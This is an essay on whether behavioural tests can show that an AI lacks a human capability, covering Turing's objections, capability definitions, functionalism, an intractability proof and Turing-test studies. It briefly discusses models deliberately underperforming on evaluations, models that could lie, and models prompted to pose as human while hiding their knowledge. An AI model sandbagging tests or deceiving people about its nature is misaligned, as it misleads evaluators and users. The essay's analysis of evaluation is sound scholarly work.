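# Can behavioural tests show that an AI lacks a capability humans have?

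## What it means to say that an AI lacks a human capability

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers, regulators and researchers use them to find out, for instance, whether a system can write working software or talk a person into a false belief. People often take a poor result as proof that the system cannot do the task. An absence claim is a claim that a system lacks a capability, as opposed to not having shown it. Familiar examples are that AI systems have no goals of their own, or cannot deceive, introspect or do a researcher's job. The evidence for such claims usually comes from behavioural evaluations, which use only what a system outputs or does, not its internal workings.

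### Turing's list of disabilities

Claims that machines lack some human capability are about as old as the digital computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed an imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He called one group of the objections he expected "arguments from various disabilities". In these, the critic grants that machines will do everything mentioned so far, but insists that nobody will ever make one do X. Turing's examples of X included being kind or friendly, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, being the subject of its own thought and doing something really new.

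Turing noted that critics usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. They are ugly, and each is built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, so the person concludes that all machines are like that. Turing called this scientific induction and thought the sample far too small. Most English children use the same reasoning when they decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Turing attributed the limitations people had noticed to the very small storage of the machines of the day, and he thought that criticising a machine for lacking diversity of behaviour was just a way of criticising its lack of storage.

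Turing replied to a few items individually. The claim that machines cannot make mistakes, he argued, confuses errors of functioning with false conclusions. An idealised machine with no mechanical faults makes no errors of functioning, but it can still print a false sentence, and one that draws conclusions by induction will sometimes do so. He also argued that a machine could be the subject of its own thought, in that it could help to write its own programs or predict the effect of changes in its own structure. A critic who meant conscious self-awareness would not accept this modest reading of the phrase. Turing suspected as much, and remarked that many of these objections were disguised forms of the argument from consciousness. Some of the dispute is therefore about what X is, which comes before the question of whether a machine has it.

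Turing's reply removes the support for the claims that machines lack certain capabilities, but it does not show that those claims are false. He made the same distinction when he discussed Ada Lovelace, who had written that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing agreed that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to believe that the engine could originate things, but not that the engine therefore lacked this capability.

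Present-day claims that an AI lacks a capability are narrower than those on Turing's list. His critics generalised from the machines they had seen to every possible machine. Someone who tests one AI system and reports that it cannot deceive generalises only about that system, from some occasions to all occasions. This is still induction from a sample, and its strength depends on what the sample contains.

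### Models, prompts and harnesses

Most of the systems now in dispute are language models. A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes text, split into small units called tokens, and computes a score for every token that might come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes the usual order of training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts text well, often using trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as good answers to instructions. Developers then commonly add a stage that uses people's preferences between answers as a reward, so that the model learns to give replies people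 find helpful and acceptable. The prompt is the text given to the finished model, and small changes in its wording can change the answer. The harness is the code around the model, which builds prompts, calls tools, tracks earlier steps and runs the model in a loop until it finishes the task.

A claim that an AI lacks a capability has to specify whether it is about the model alone or the model together with the software around it. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with the function that its parameters and architecture compute. They count everything else, including the prompt, the rule for picking tokens and any content filter, as background conditions of the test. Evaluators can also treat the model and the surrounding software as one system, and this choice can reverse the verdict. Van Duijn and colleagues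 describe language models that failed to coordinate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, but played reasonably once the software around them added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. For this reason, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, want evaluators to record the exact version of the system, its settings and tools, and its budget of tokens or queries.

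### Succeeding if it tried

Harding and Sharadin adapt an old philosophical analysis of human ability. On their account, a model has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions in which, across a range of test questions, the model reliably does X when its output is best explained as directed at doing X.

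"Trying" here is a label for what best explains an output, and it doesn't imply a will. The two philosophers propose a behavioural check for it. Suppose a model is asked for 23 + 34 and answers 57. If the output was directed at addition, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question also gets this sum right, but it still answers 57 when the numbers change, so repetition explains its output better than addition does.

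The definition distinguishes competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is what the subject does on a particular occasion. Linguists and psychologists have used this distinction since Noam Chomsky's work of the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin illustrate it with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get them wrong in a badly lit room, but he has not lost the skill. For a language model, the phrasing of the prompt or the way the software cuts text into tokens may have the same effect as bad lighting. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model straight out of pretraining taking a false-belief test, which checks whether a subject can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. The model may be unable to reply in the required format and yet give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

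### A model that never lies in tests

A model lies, in the sense used here, when it asserts something that its other answers imply is false, in a way aimed at getting the listener to believe it. A wrong date given by mistake is not a lie. Suppose a developer asks a model ten thousand questions, many of them designed so that a false answer would be advantageous, and the model tells the truth every time. What has the developer learned about whether the model can lie?

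The developer may say that the model does not lie. This claim describes how the model has behaved, and perhaps how it tends to behave. Researchers call such a tendency a propensity, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. A low test score can result from a system's propensities rather than a lack of skill. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with high communication skills and a low tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks.

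A more careful developer says that the model does not lie under the conditions tested, and lists the prompts, harness and settings used. The ten thousand answers alone support no more than that. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues more generally that a capability claim is a claim about a testing configuration unless it also describes the elicitation, the effort made to draw out the system's best performance.

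The claim that the model *cannot* lie is much stronger. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, it means that there are no background conditions in which the model reliably succeeds when it tries to lie. Under their protocol for testing such a claim, the evaluator discards every output in which the model was not trying to do the thing in question. In this example that removes all ten thousand outputs, leaving no observations that bear on the claim. Nobody would conclude from a spotless record that a *person* was unable to lie, because everyone knows a good deal about what people can do. Evaluators have no comparable knowledge about a new model, so the record doesn't show whether it can lie.

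To support the claim that a model cannot deceive, the developer needs to observe attempts. The developer could have the model play a bluffing game, in which it must convince an opponent that it holds a card it does not hold. The model's story should change when the card changes, but not when the rules are reworded. If the bluffs work over many deals, the model can deceive, at least at cards. If it keeps trying and the opponent detects the bluff every time, the developer has the first real evidence of inability. That evidence would still concern card games, and how far it applies to misleading an employer depends on how alike the two tasks are. Similarly, Kevin's success with forged Yuan vases is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two resemble each other.

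Defining a capability as something a model would succeed at if it tried causes trouble when nothing can make the model try. Harding and Sharadin hold that training on people's preferences mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things, and leaves the underlying capability in place but suppressed. But if the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, most people would want to say that it had lost the ability, even though "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether that conditional has a determinate truth value. They offer a repair from the philosophical literature, which requires that the model have some action practically available to it by which it would succeed. They measure availability by the probability that the model produces the relevant strings of text. On the repaired definition, a model that gave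 lies almost no probability under any conditions would be unable to lie. This seems right, but asking a model ten thousand questions under one set of conditions doesn't test whether the probability stays that low under others.

### What a success or a failure proves

By this definition, a model has a capability if there is some set of conditions in which it succeeds when it tries. One genuine success therefore shows that the model has the capability. Saying that it lacks the capability is a claim about every set of conditions, so a failure shows absence only if the tester can rule out every other explanation. The prompt may have been unclear or the test harness too crude. The model may have declined the task or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The comparison with humans may have been unfair.

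Evaluators know about this asymmetry. Ahmed Mahran of the software company Incorta describes it as widely known in the preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), and quotes an earlier statement by Barnett and Thiergart that evaluations "can establish lower bounds on AI capabilities" but not upper bounds. Harding and Sharadin's protocol has the same gap. It tells the evaluator to try several sets of background conditions, and to declare the model unable if there is no set in which it succeeds. But trying several sets can't rule out success in an untried one. A negative verdict therefore always goes beyond the tests behind it, though by less as testers vary the conditions more widely and see more real attempts fail. Repeated failure of that sort is decent evidence that the model lacks the capability.

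The word "genuine" matters because successes can mislead too. Kevin might have memorised which vases are forgeries, or he might be sorting them by wear, when the worn ones happen to be the fakes. Harding and Sharadin cite real examples of both. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers use to test causal reasoning. BERT, an earlier language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but McCoy and colleagues traced much of that success to simple shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell. A success can also be luck. A program that picks every token at random has some chance of producing a correct proof, but nobody would credit it with the ability to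 prove theorems. A genuine success therefore means reliable success in at least one set of conditions, on material that the system could not handle by memory or shortcuts.

The asymmetry survives this qualification, I think for a fairly simple reason that the examples bring out.

A tester can check each rival explanation of a success with a specific test: fresh questions for memorisation, awkward cases for shortcuts, and repetition for luck. The rival explanations of a failure cannot all be listed, so a tester who has ruled out ten may have missed another. Successes are weak evidence of a capability, however, when a different capability would produce the same behaviour in all conditions. Harding and Sharadin concede that their behavioural check cannot separate two such capabilities, and suggest that real understanding of language and sensitivity to which words occur together may be an example.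 This hardly matters for the claim that an AI cannot do a researcher's job, because people want to know about the work itself, but it may matter a lot for introspection.

### Three claims of parity

Claims that machines match humans need the same care. Van Duijn and colleagues warn against reading human traits too easily into a model's output, and equally against what the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial, dismissing a capacity because it does not appear in a recognisably human form. The claim that machines can do what humans do can also mean different things.

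A particular machine has parity of capability with humans when it has the same capability they do, not merely similar outputs. Evidence of parity must show that this machine reliably succeeds when it attempts the task, at a level that people reach on the same task.

A machine is behaviourally indistinguishable from a human if a given observer, under given conditions, cannot tell its outputs from a human's. This does not require the two to have the same capabilities, as Turing showed by comparing two machines. A differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print for the value of π, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two apart. Equal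 capability does not guarantee indistinguishability either. A machine that did everything people do might be identified by the accuracy of its arithmetic, and Turing expected a machine playing the imitation game to make deliberate mistakes. In the example of the truthful model, a reader might be unable to tell its ten thousand answers from those of an honest woman, and would still not know whether the model could lie as well as she could.

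Parity in principle is the claim that some possible machine could have every capability a human has. It can be true even if every existing machine falls far short. Turing came close to this claim in his reply to Lovelace. He argued that the Analytical Engine was a universal digital computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could mimic any other machine that works in discrete steps. If any such machine could originate something, the Analytical Engine could in a sense have done so too. This leaves open whether any such machine can. Some philosophers doubt parity in principle for consciousness in particular. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) cites Ned Block's suggestion of a "meat condition", a biological requirement that no computation would meet. That doubt applies to a capability such as deception or research only if the capability depends on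 consciousness.

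## The argument that brains and machines differ only in what they are made of

The usual case for parity in principle starts from the observation that a brain is a physical object. Neurons can plan a journey or tell a lie, so it seems that some other material, in the right arrangement, should be able to do the same. In steps, the argument is:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. What a brain can do depends on the function it computes, or on how its parts affect one another. Its material matters only because it makes this possible.
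3. Something other than brain tissue could compute the same function or have the same organisation.
4. Therefore some possible machine could have every capability that a human has.

Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised rather than what it is made of. Multiple realisability is the idea that the same mental state or capacity can occur in different materials. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made both prominent in the 1960s. He argued that pain is unlikely to be one particular chemical state, since mammals, reptiles and octopuses presumably all feel it with rather different nervous systems. He thought they share a state with the same role, meaning that it has similar causes and leads to similar behaviour.

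*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) uses the less contentious example of sorting a list. Many procedures will put a list in order, and brains, computers, water pipes or a group of people can carry them out. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, point out that how many materials will do depends on how finely one describes the task. Manufacturers can make corkscrews from many materials, but only plastic will do for a plastic corkscrew of a certain shape. Similarly, far more systems can add two numbers than could add them with a human's typical slips and pauses.

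### Physical brains and universal computers

Turing connected brains with computers through the universal machine, the idea behind his reply to Lovelace. People in his day thought it important that computers and nervous systems both use electricity. Turing considered this a superstition, because Babbage's engine was designed to be entirely mechanical and yet was, in theory, equivalent to an electronic computer. He recommended looking for similarities of function instead.

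Turing also admitted that the nervous system does not work in discrete steps, so universality does not strictly cover it. A small error about the size of one nerve impulse can make a large difference to the size of the next. He answered with the comparison to the differential analyser, which supports the claim that a machine's behaviour could be indistinguishable from a human's, but not that the two have the same capabilities.

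Applying the universal machine to brains directly requires a stronger principle than the original Church-Turing thesis, which covers only what a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) sets out this stronger principle in order to attack it. The physicist David Deutsch extended the thesis to nature by proposing that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Ordinary computers cannot do this for quantum systems, so Deutsch introduced a universal quantum computer. The argument then treats the brain as a closed quantum system, which changes over time according to the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H describes the system's energy and ħ is a constant of nature. A quantum computer could apply this operator to the brain's initial state and so simulate the brain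 to any desired accuracy.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that nobody could specify H and the initial state for roughly 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings with which a brain constantly exchanges energy. They argue that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict what happens in an open environment.

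Only the first of these objections bears on whether such a machine could exist. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists themselves, doubt that anyone can obtain a model of a complex system's dynamics, but they do not claim that the dynamics would be uncomputable once known. This is a serious difficulty for an engineer who wants to copy a brain, but there may be other ways to match what a brain can do. *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer that found winning moves very differently from Garry Kasparov.

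Landgrebe and Smith would say that life, unlike chess, has no fixed rules. They describe human behaviour and its environment as non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages over the past need not hold in the future. A system that makes few errors on its training data is therefore not guaranteed to do well later. That is true, but it does not make success impossible, and people also have only the past to learn from.

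### Replacing neurons one at a time

The philosopher Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, precisely defines "the same organisation". A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and how the next states and outputs depend on the present states and inputs. It leaves out what the parts are made of. Chalmers chooses a level of detail fine enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, he thinks the level of neurons is likely to be enough.

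Two systems with the same organisation at this level would behave alike in every situation, so if one would succeed at a task when it tried, the other would too. This is enough to show that they share capabilities such as arithmetic and planning. Chalmers asks whether they would also have the same experiences.

Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, one by one. Each chip receives the signals that the old neuron received and sends the signals it would have sent, so the brain ends up all silicon with its organisation unchanged. If this silicon brain experiences nothing, then experience either vanished at a single replacement, which would be a break unlike any other in the known laws of nature, or faded gradually. If it faded, then partway through the replacement there was a person with faded experience, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe sees faint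 pink where he used to see bright red, yet he says that the uniforms are bright red and judges that they look that way. Joe is perfectly rational but wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the experience never faded.

In a second thought experiment, Chalmers considers the possibility that silicon changes experience without removing it. He imagines a switch that alternates between a circuit of neurons in a person's brain and a silicon duplicate. If the material affected colour experience, flipping the switch could change the person's experience of an apple from red to blue and back without the person noticing.

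John Searle, a leading critic of functionalism, gave a different version of the replacement story in 1992. His patient goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain corresponds to his new horror, because the remaining neurons do exactly what they did before and the chips do only what the old neurons did.

Chalmers offers this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. He expects that someone who went through the switching experiment would report no change, and that others would find this evidence hard to dispute. But the setup guarantees that report whether or not the experience changed, so the report cannot show that the experience stayed the same. Pober and Schwitzgebel also think it is reasonable to doubt what people would say during the replacement.

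### Whether silicon could do a neuron's work

The replacement story assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Pober and Schwitzgebel think this is probably false, although they believe that consciousness can occur in very different materials. They credit the objection to the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block. The speed of a signal depends on the lengths of the fibres that carry it, and small differences in timing can have large effects later. A cell membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond differently to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes straight through membranes and acts on structures inside the cell. Blood flow and the supporting glial cells also matter, and many changes build up in a neuron without making it fire at once. A device that reproduced all of this would probably have to be another neuron.

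Neurons also use energy to keep themselves alive, and Godfrey-Smith has suggested that consciousness may depend on this metabolism. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a related position, biological naturalism, which holds that consciousness depends on intrinsic properties of its biological material. One candidate is autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces and maintains itself. On this view, a chip that matched a neuron's inputs and outputs would still lack something consciousness depends on.

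Chalmers sees little evidence that silicon could not do a neuron's work, but he allows that it might not be able to. If it can't, no silicon duplicate of a brain could exist, and his principle would not apply to silicon. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with a world in which every conscious system consists of neurons, glia and the like, because the laws of nature prevent anything else from having the required organisation. So the gradual replacement argument may support the claim that organisation is what matters, but it cannot also establish that other materials can have that organisation, because it assumes this from the start.

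These biological details are a strong objection to copying a human being exactly, but a much weaker one to building a machine that does what humans do in its own way. Pober and Schwitzgebel make a similar distinction about consciousness. Even if humanlike consciousness needs something very like human neurons, they say, other kinds may not. They assume that over the history of the observable universe, at least a thousand alien species have pursued goals, communicated and cooperated in complex ways, or will do so. That is a tiny fraction of the number implied by a median scientific estimate of more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. These species probably differ in chemistry. Life in clouds of sulphuric acid, for example, might use silicon in ways that life on Earth does not. Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that it would be suspiciously lucky if only the species with our chemistry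 were conscious.

Nobody has observed any of these species, so the argument depends on estimates at almost every step. It gives some reason to doubt that human chemistry is special. But extending a conclusion about evolved organisms with unfamiliar chemistry to computer chips would take much more argument.

### Simulated sums and simulated storms

In his best-known objection, from 1980, Searle imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that people outside took him for a Chinese speaker. He would still understand no Chinese, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, whatever chips can do. He saw no more reason to expect a simulated mind to think than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make anyone wet. Searle accepted that the brain is a physical machine. He held that it produces a mind through its particular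 causal powers, and that an artificial mind would need equivalent ones.

Chalmers answers by extending his replacement story. Tiny people take over the work of the neurons, then fewer and fewer of them share it, until a single person with written records does everything. Chalmers argues that if the causal organisation survives, the whole system has the original experiences, although the person inside it does not. Someone who shares Searle's intuition may reject this conclusion, and Chalmers admits that appeals to intuition on either side tend to end in a stand-off.

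The comparison with a rainstorm works only for some things. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated calculation gives the actual answer, a simulated chess player can beat a human opponent, and a simulated planner's route will get a driver to the station. Having these capabilities means reliably producing the right results for the right reasons, in the sense that the results change when the problem changes. A machine that does this can do sums or plan routes, whatever it is made of.

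Pain is different, because a person can act out pain without feeling any. Suppose a machine flinched, complained and avoided damage exactly as people do. A functionalist who accepted that it had the right internal organisation would say it was in pain, while Searle and Seth could accept all the same observations and deny that it was.

Many disputed capabilities can be defined either by what a system does or by what it experiences. Introspection can mean reporting accurately on one's own internal states, which a machine might do without experiencing anything. It can also mean being aware of those states, which brings back the dispute about consciousness. Understanding Chinese has the same two meanings. In Searle's example, everyone outside the room gets good answers, even though he argues that the man inside doesn't understand Chinese. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a machine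 to fail at translation, negotiation or deceit, and anyone who uses it to predict such a failure has misread it.

### From a possible machine to the machine under test

Even if the argument succeeds, and some possible machine could do everything a human can, it does not follow that the machine an evaluator is testing has any particular capability. A pocket calculator is also a physical system made of silicon, so if the argument showed that a language model could plan, it would also show that the calculator could.

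Universality does not close this gap, because the evaluator is testing a particular model, with its own parameters and perhaps some software around it. The computer that runs the model could in principle run any other program too, including one with every human capability if such a program exists, but the evaluator would then be testing a different system on the same chips.

Pober and Schwitzgebel treat the two questions separately. They argue that consciousness can occur in very different materials, but they see no good evidence that current technology has produced a conscious machine. Schwitzgebel's earlier blog post *New in Draft* (2024) describes a joint paper that gives a reason for caution about current chatbots in particular. Its "Mimicry Argument" opposes attributing consciousness to systems designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness. Pober would assume that present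 computer chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can, but Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to rule them out because of their material alone.

A theorem about neural networks leaves a similar gap. In the version Landgrebe and Smith discuss, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, if the inputs stay within a bounded range. So if a human capability amounts to such a function, there is a network that approximates it. Landgrebe and Smith rightly object that the theorem does not show that training on finite data will find that network.

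### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that no feasible training on data will find a suitable program. They grant that such a program exists, since they accept that cognition is a form of computation, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

Their proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, present or future. Each sample pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with a behaviour that a human might show in it. From such samples Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves in a human-like way. The standard is very low. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set that humans might show in situation *s*. A random guess is right with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|, and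 Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations become longer, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. The learning method can also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success stays above one divided by some fixed power of *n*.

The proof works by contradiction, using an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the solver must say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, meaning that the work needed quickly becomes infeasible as the strings get longer. Like other results of this kind, his proof relies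 on the widely held belief that certain well-known hard problems have no fast solution.

Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could give the method the puzzle's samples, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour. The solver would run the method many times, test the resulting programs on fresh samples and keep the best one. The labels would be predictable if that program clearly beat a coin toss, and almost certainly unpredictable if it did not. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

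They use this to support a sweeping absence claim. They argue that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", and that anyone who finds one very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They apply the same conclusion to language, reasoning and perception, because people use these in an unlimited range of situations. If they are right, evaluators know before testing a system that any impressive result will be misleading.

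Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the step where the solver gives Ingenia's method the puzzle's samples. Ingenia needs a method that learns from human behaviour, but the puzzle's samples can follow any pattern that an efficient program can generate, including patterns that no human would produce. Human behaviour is highly structured; chess players' moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. A method could use that structure to learn human behaviour well and still fail completely on the puzzle, without contradiction. The proof does show that no fast method can learn from arbitrary data, but computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s.

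Guerzhoy also points out that the mathematics contains nothing specific to people. If one replaced human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same proof would show that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do this years ago. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and it would have to allow for inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, seem to learn well from photographs because their design suits natural images. Finding a few kinds of human behaviour that nobody could learn to predict would not be enough. A person encoding messages with a secret key produces such behaviour, but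 this reveals little about whether a machine could learn to hold a conversation.

Guerzhoy's objection looks decisive against the proof as published. He does not claim to show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and he agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues are still right that a machine can be possible in principle but beyond anyone's ability to build. However, they have not shown that this is true of human-like AI, so their theorem gives evaluators no reason to discount a good test result in advance.

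### "It is only a machine"

People sometimes say that a language model cannot plan or deceive because it is only a machine. That is a good reason only if no machine could plan or deceive, which the parity argument makes very hard to believe for capabilities that consist in what a system does. A claim that a particular model can or cannot plan needs evidence about that model, such as how it works inside or how it did on problems it was really trying to solve. The fact that brains are physical too is not evidence that the model can plan.

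The argument is less effective for pain. Anyone who agrees with Searle or Seth has a reason to think that the material matters. They could agree with functionalists completely about how a machine behaves and still disagree about pain, so no behavioural test will settle the dispute.

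## Making a machine indistinguishable from a human by limiting it

Turing expected a machine playing the imitation game to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because accurate answers could reveal that it was a machine. In the sample conversation in his 1950 paper, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, then gives an answer that is 100 too small.

Another argument for parity is that if people behave as they do because of their limits, a machine with the same limits should behave like a person. But the machine Turing had in mind does not share people's limits in arithmetic; it can add perfectly well and makes mistakes to hide this. An interrogator would see the same wrong answers from a machine that really was bad at arithmetic.

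A tester can also make the human and the machine harder to tell apart by limiting the human. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) examines a chess experiment that Turing described in 1948, in which a player has to tell whether the opponent is a person or a "paper machine", a chess program that somebody works through by hand. Turing specified that the human players should be rather poor at chess. Temtsin and Bartneck argue that this made them more like the machine, because weak players mostly search through possible moves, while strong players rely more on recognising familiar positions.

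### Limits of time, computation and communication

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces many features of human intelligence to three limits, the first of which is time. A person has less than a million hours of experience to learn from, and anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on over 400 billion tokens, roughly what a person would produce by talking nonstop for 5,000 years.

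People also have limited computation, because each of them has to solve every problem with one brain. Griffiths illustrates this with the Rubik's cube. Computers have found the shortest solution from every position, never more than 20 moves, but these solutions form a huge lookup table with little structure. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They memorise dozens or hundreds of short sequences and work through subgoals, such as finishing one side, and their method fits in a booklet. Finally, human communication is limited, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. People have to teach, talk and write, whereas one machine can pass what it has learned directly to another.

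Griffiths suggests that machines may learn more as people do when they face similar limits, such as having to learn a new task from a few examples. That is plausible, but it would not make them indistinguishable from people. Limits rule out some ways of solving a problem but don't determine which of the remaining ways a machine will use. Even people use several different methods to solve a Rubik's Cube. What a learner concludes also depends on its inductive biases, and Griffiths compares evolution to a long period of pretraining that gave people theirs. A machine with only a child's few years of experience, and none of a child's biases, would probably not learn what the child learns. Copying those biases as well would mean copying a human mind, which is much harder than restricting a machine.

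Griffiths's account also counts against some claims that an AI lacks a human capability. People form subgoals because they cannot plan all the way to the end, and a system with enough computation does not need subgoals. Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien because they could not see what the moves were for, but this does not show that the systems could not plan.

### A Turing test with two witnesses

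A prompt can make a language model's output look more limited without changing the model. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) measured how much difference this makes. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to decide which was the person. The interrogators and human witnesses were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

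Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. The plain prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With the persona prompt, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. With the plain prompt, they picked GPT-4.5 in 36% and LLaMa in 38%. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, in 23% of its games, which confirmed that they could often spot a weak imitation.

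GPT-4.5's parameters were the same under both prompts. An evaluator who had tried the model only with the plain prompt, and only on the students, would have seen it win 28% of its games and might have wrongly reported that it could not pass. The choice of interrogators also mattered. With the plain prompt, the model won 42% of its games against the people from Prolific, which was not reliably worse than chance.

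In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego article about the study, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so. The results fit this, but the evidence that the models are less able comes from a single plain prompt, and the study found that a different prompt can change the results a lot.

The interrogators mostly made small talk. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, although a witness's ignorance was one of the better reasons for judging it human. A language model therefore has to pretend not to know things that few people know, much as Turing's machine had to pretend to be bad at arithmetic. Playing a teenager who uses slang may help the model do this, but it still has the knowledge.

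Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games, more often than they chose the real person. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or departs from their idea of an AI. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. The 73% win rate also means that the witnesses differed in a way that could be used to tell them apart. Someone who knew the results and always reversed the interrogator's choice would have correctly identified GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games.

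Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, criticise an earlier report of the experiment, objecting that participants switched between the roles of interrogator and witness and earned nothing extra for a correct verdict. In their own enhanced test, each person had one role and had to pass a short quiz on the instructions. The interrogator and the human witness both received a bonus if the interrogator chose correctly. An off-the-shelf language model could pass a simple two-minute test with a single chat window, but it failed the enhanced test. Because Rahimov and colleagues changed several things at once, the comparison cannot show which change mattered.

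Longer conversations alone may not be enough to tell machines from humans. When Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 15-minute games, the newer GPT-5 won 59% of its games with the persona prompt and LLaMa won 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%.

### Recorded speech

Speech gives judges more evidence than text does. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Volunteers recorded conversations with them, usually 20 to 60 seconds long, and 397 other people listened to recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human. None of the systems passed. Listeners took them for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. The researchers had even removed many of the human conversations in which speakers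 interrupted each other, because the systems could not yet imitate this.

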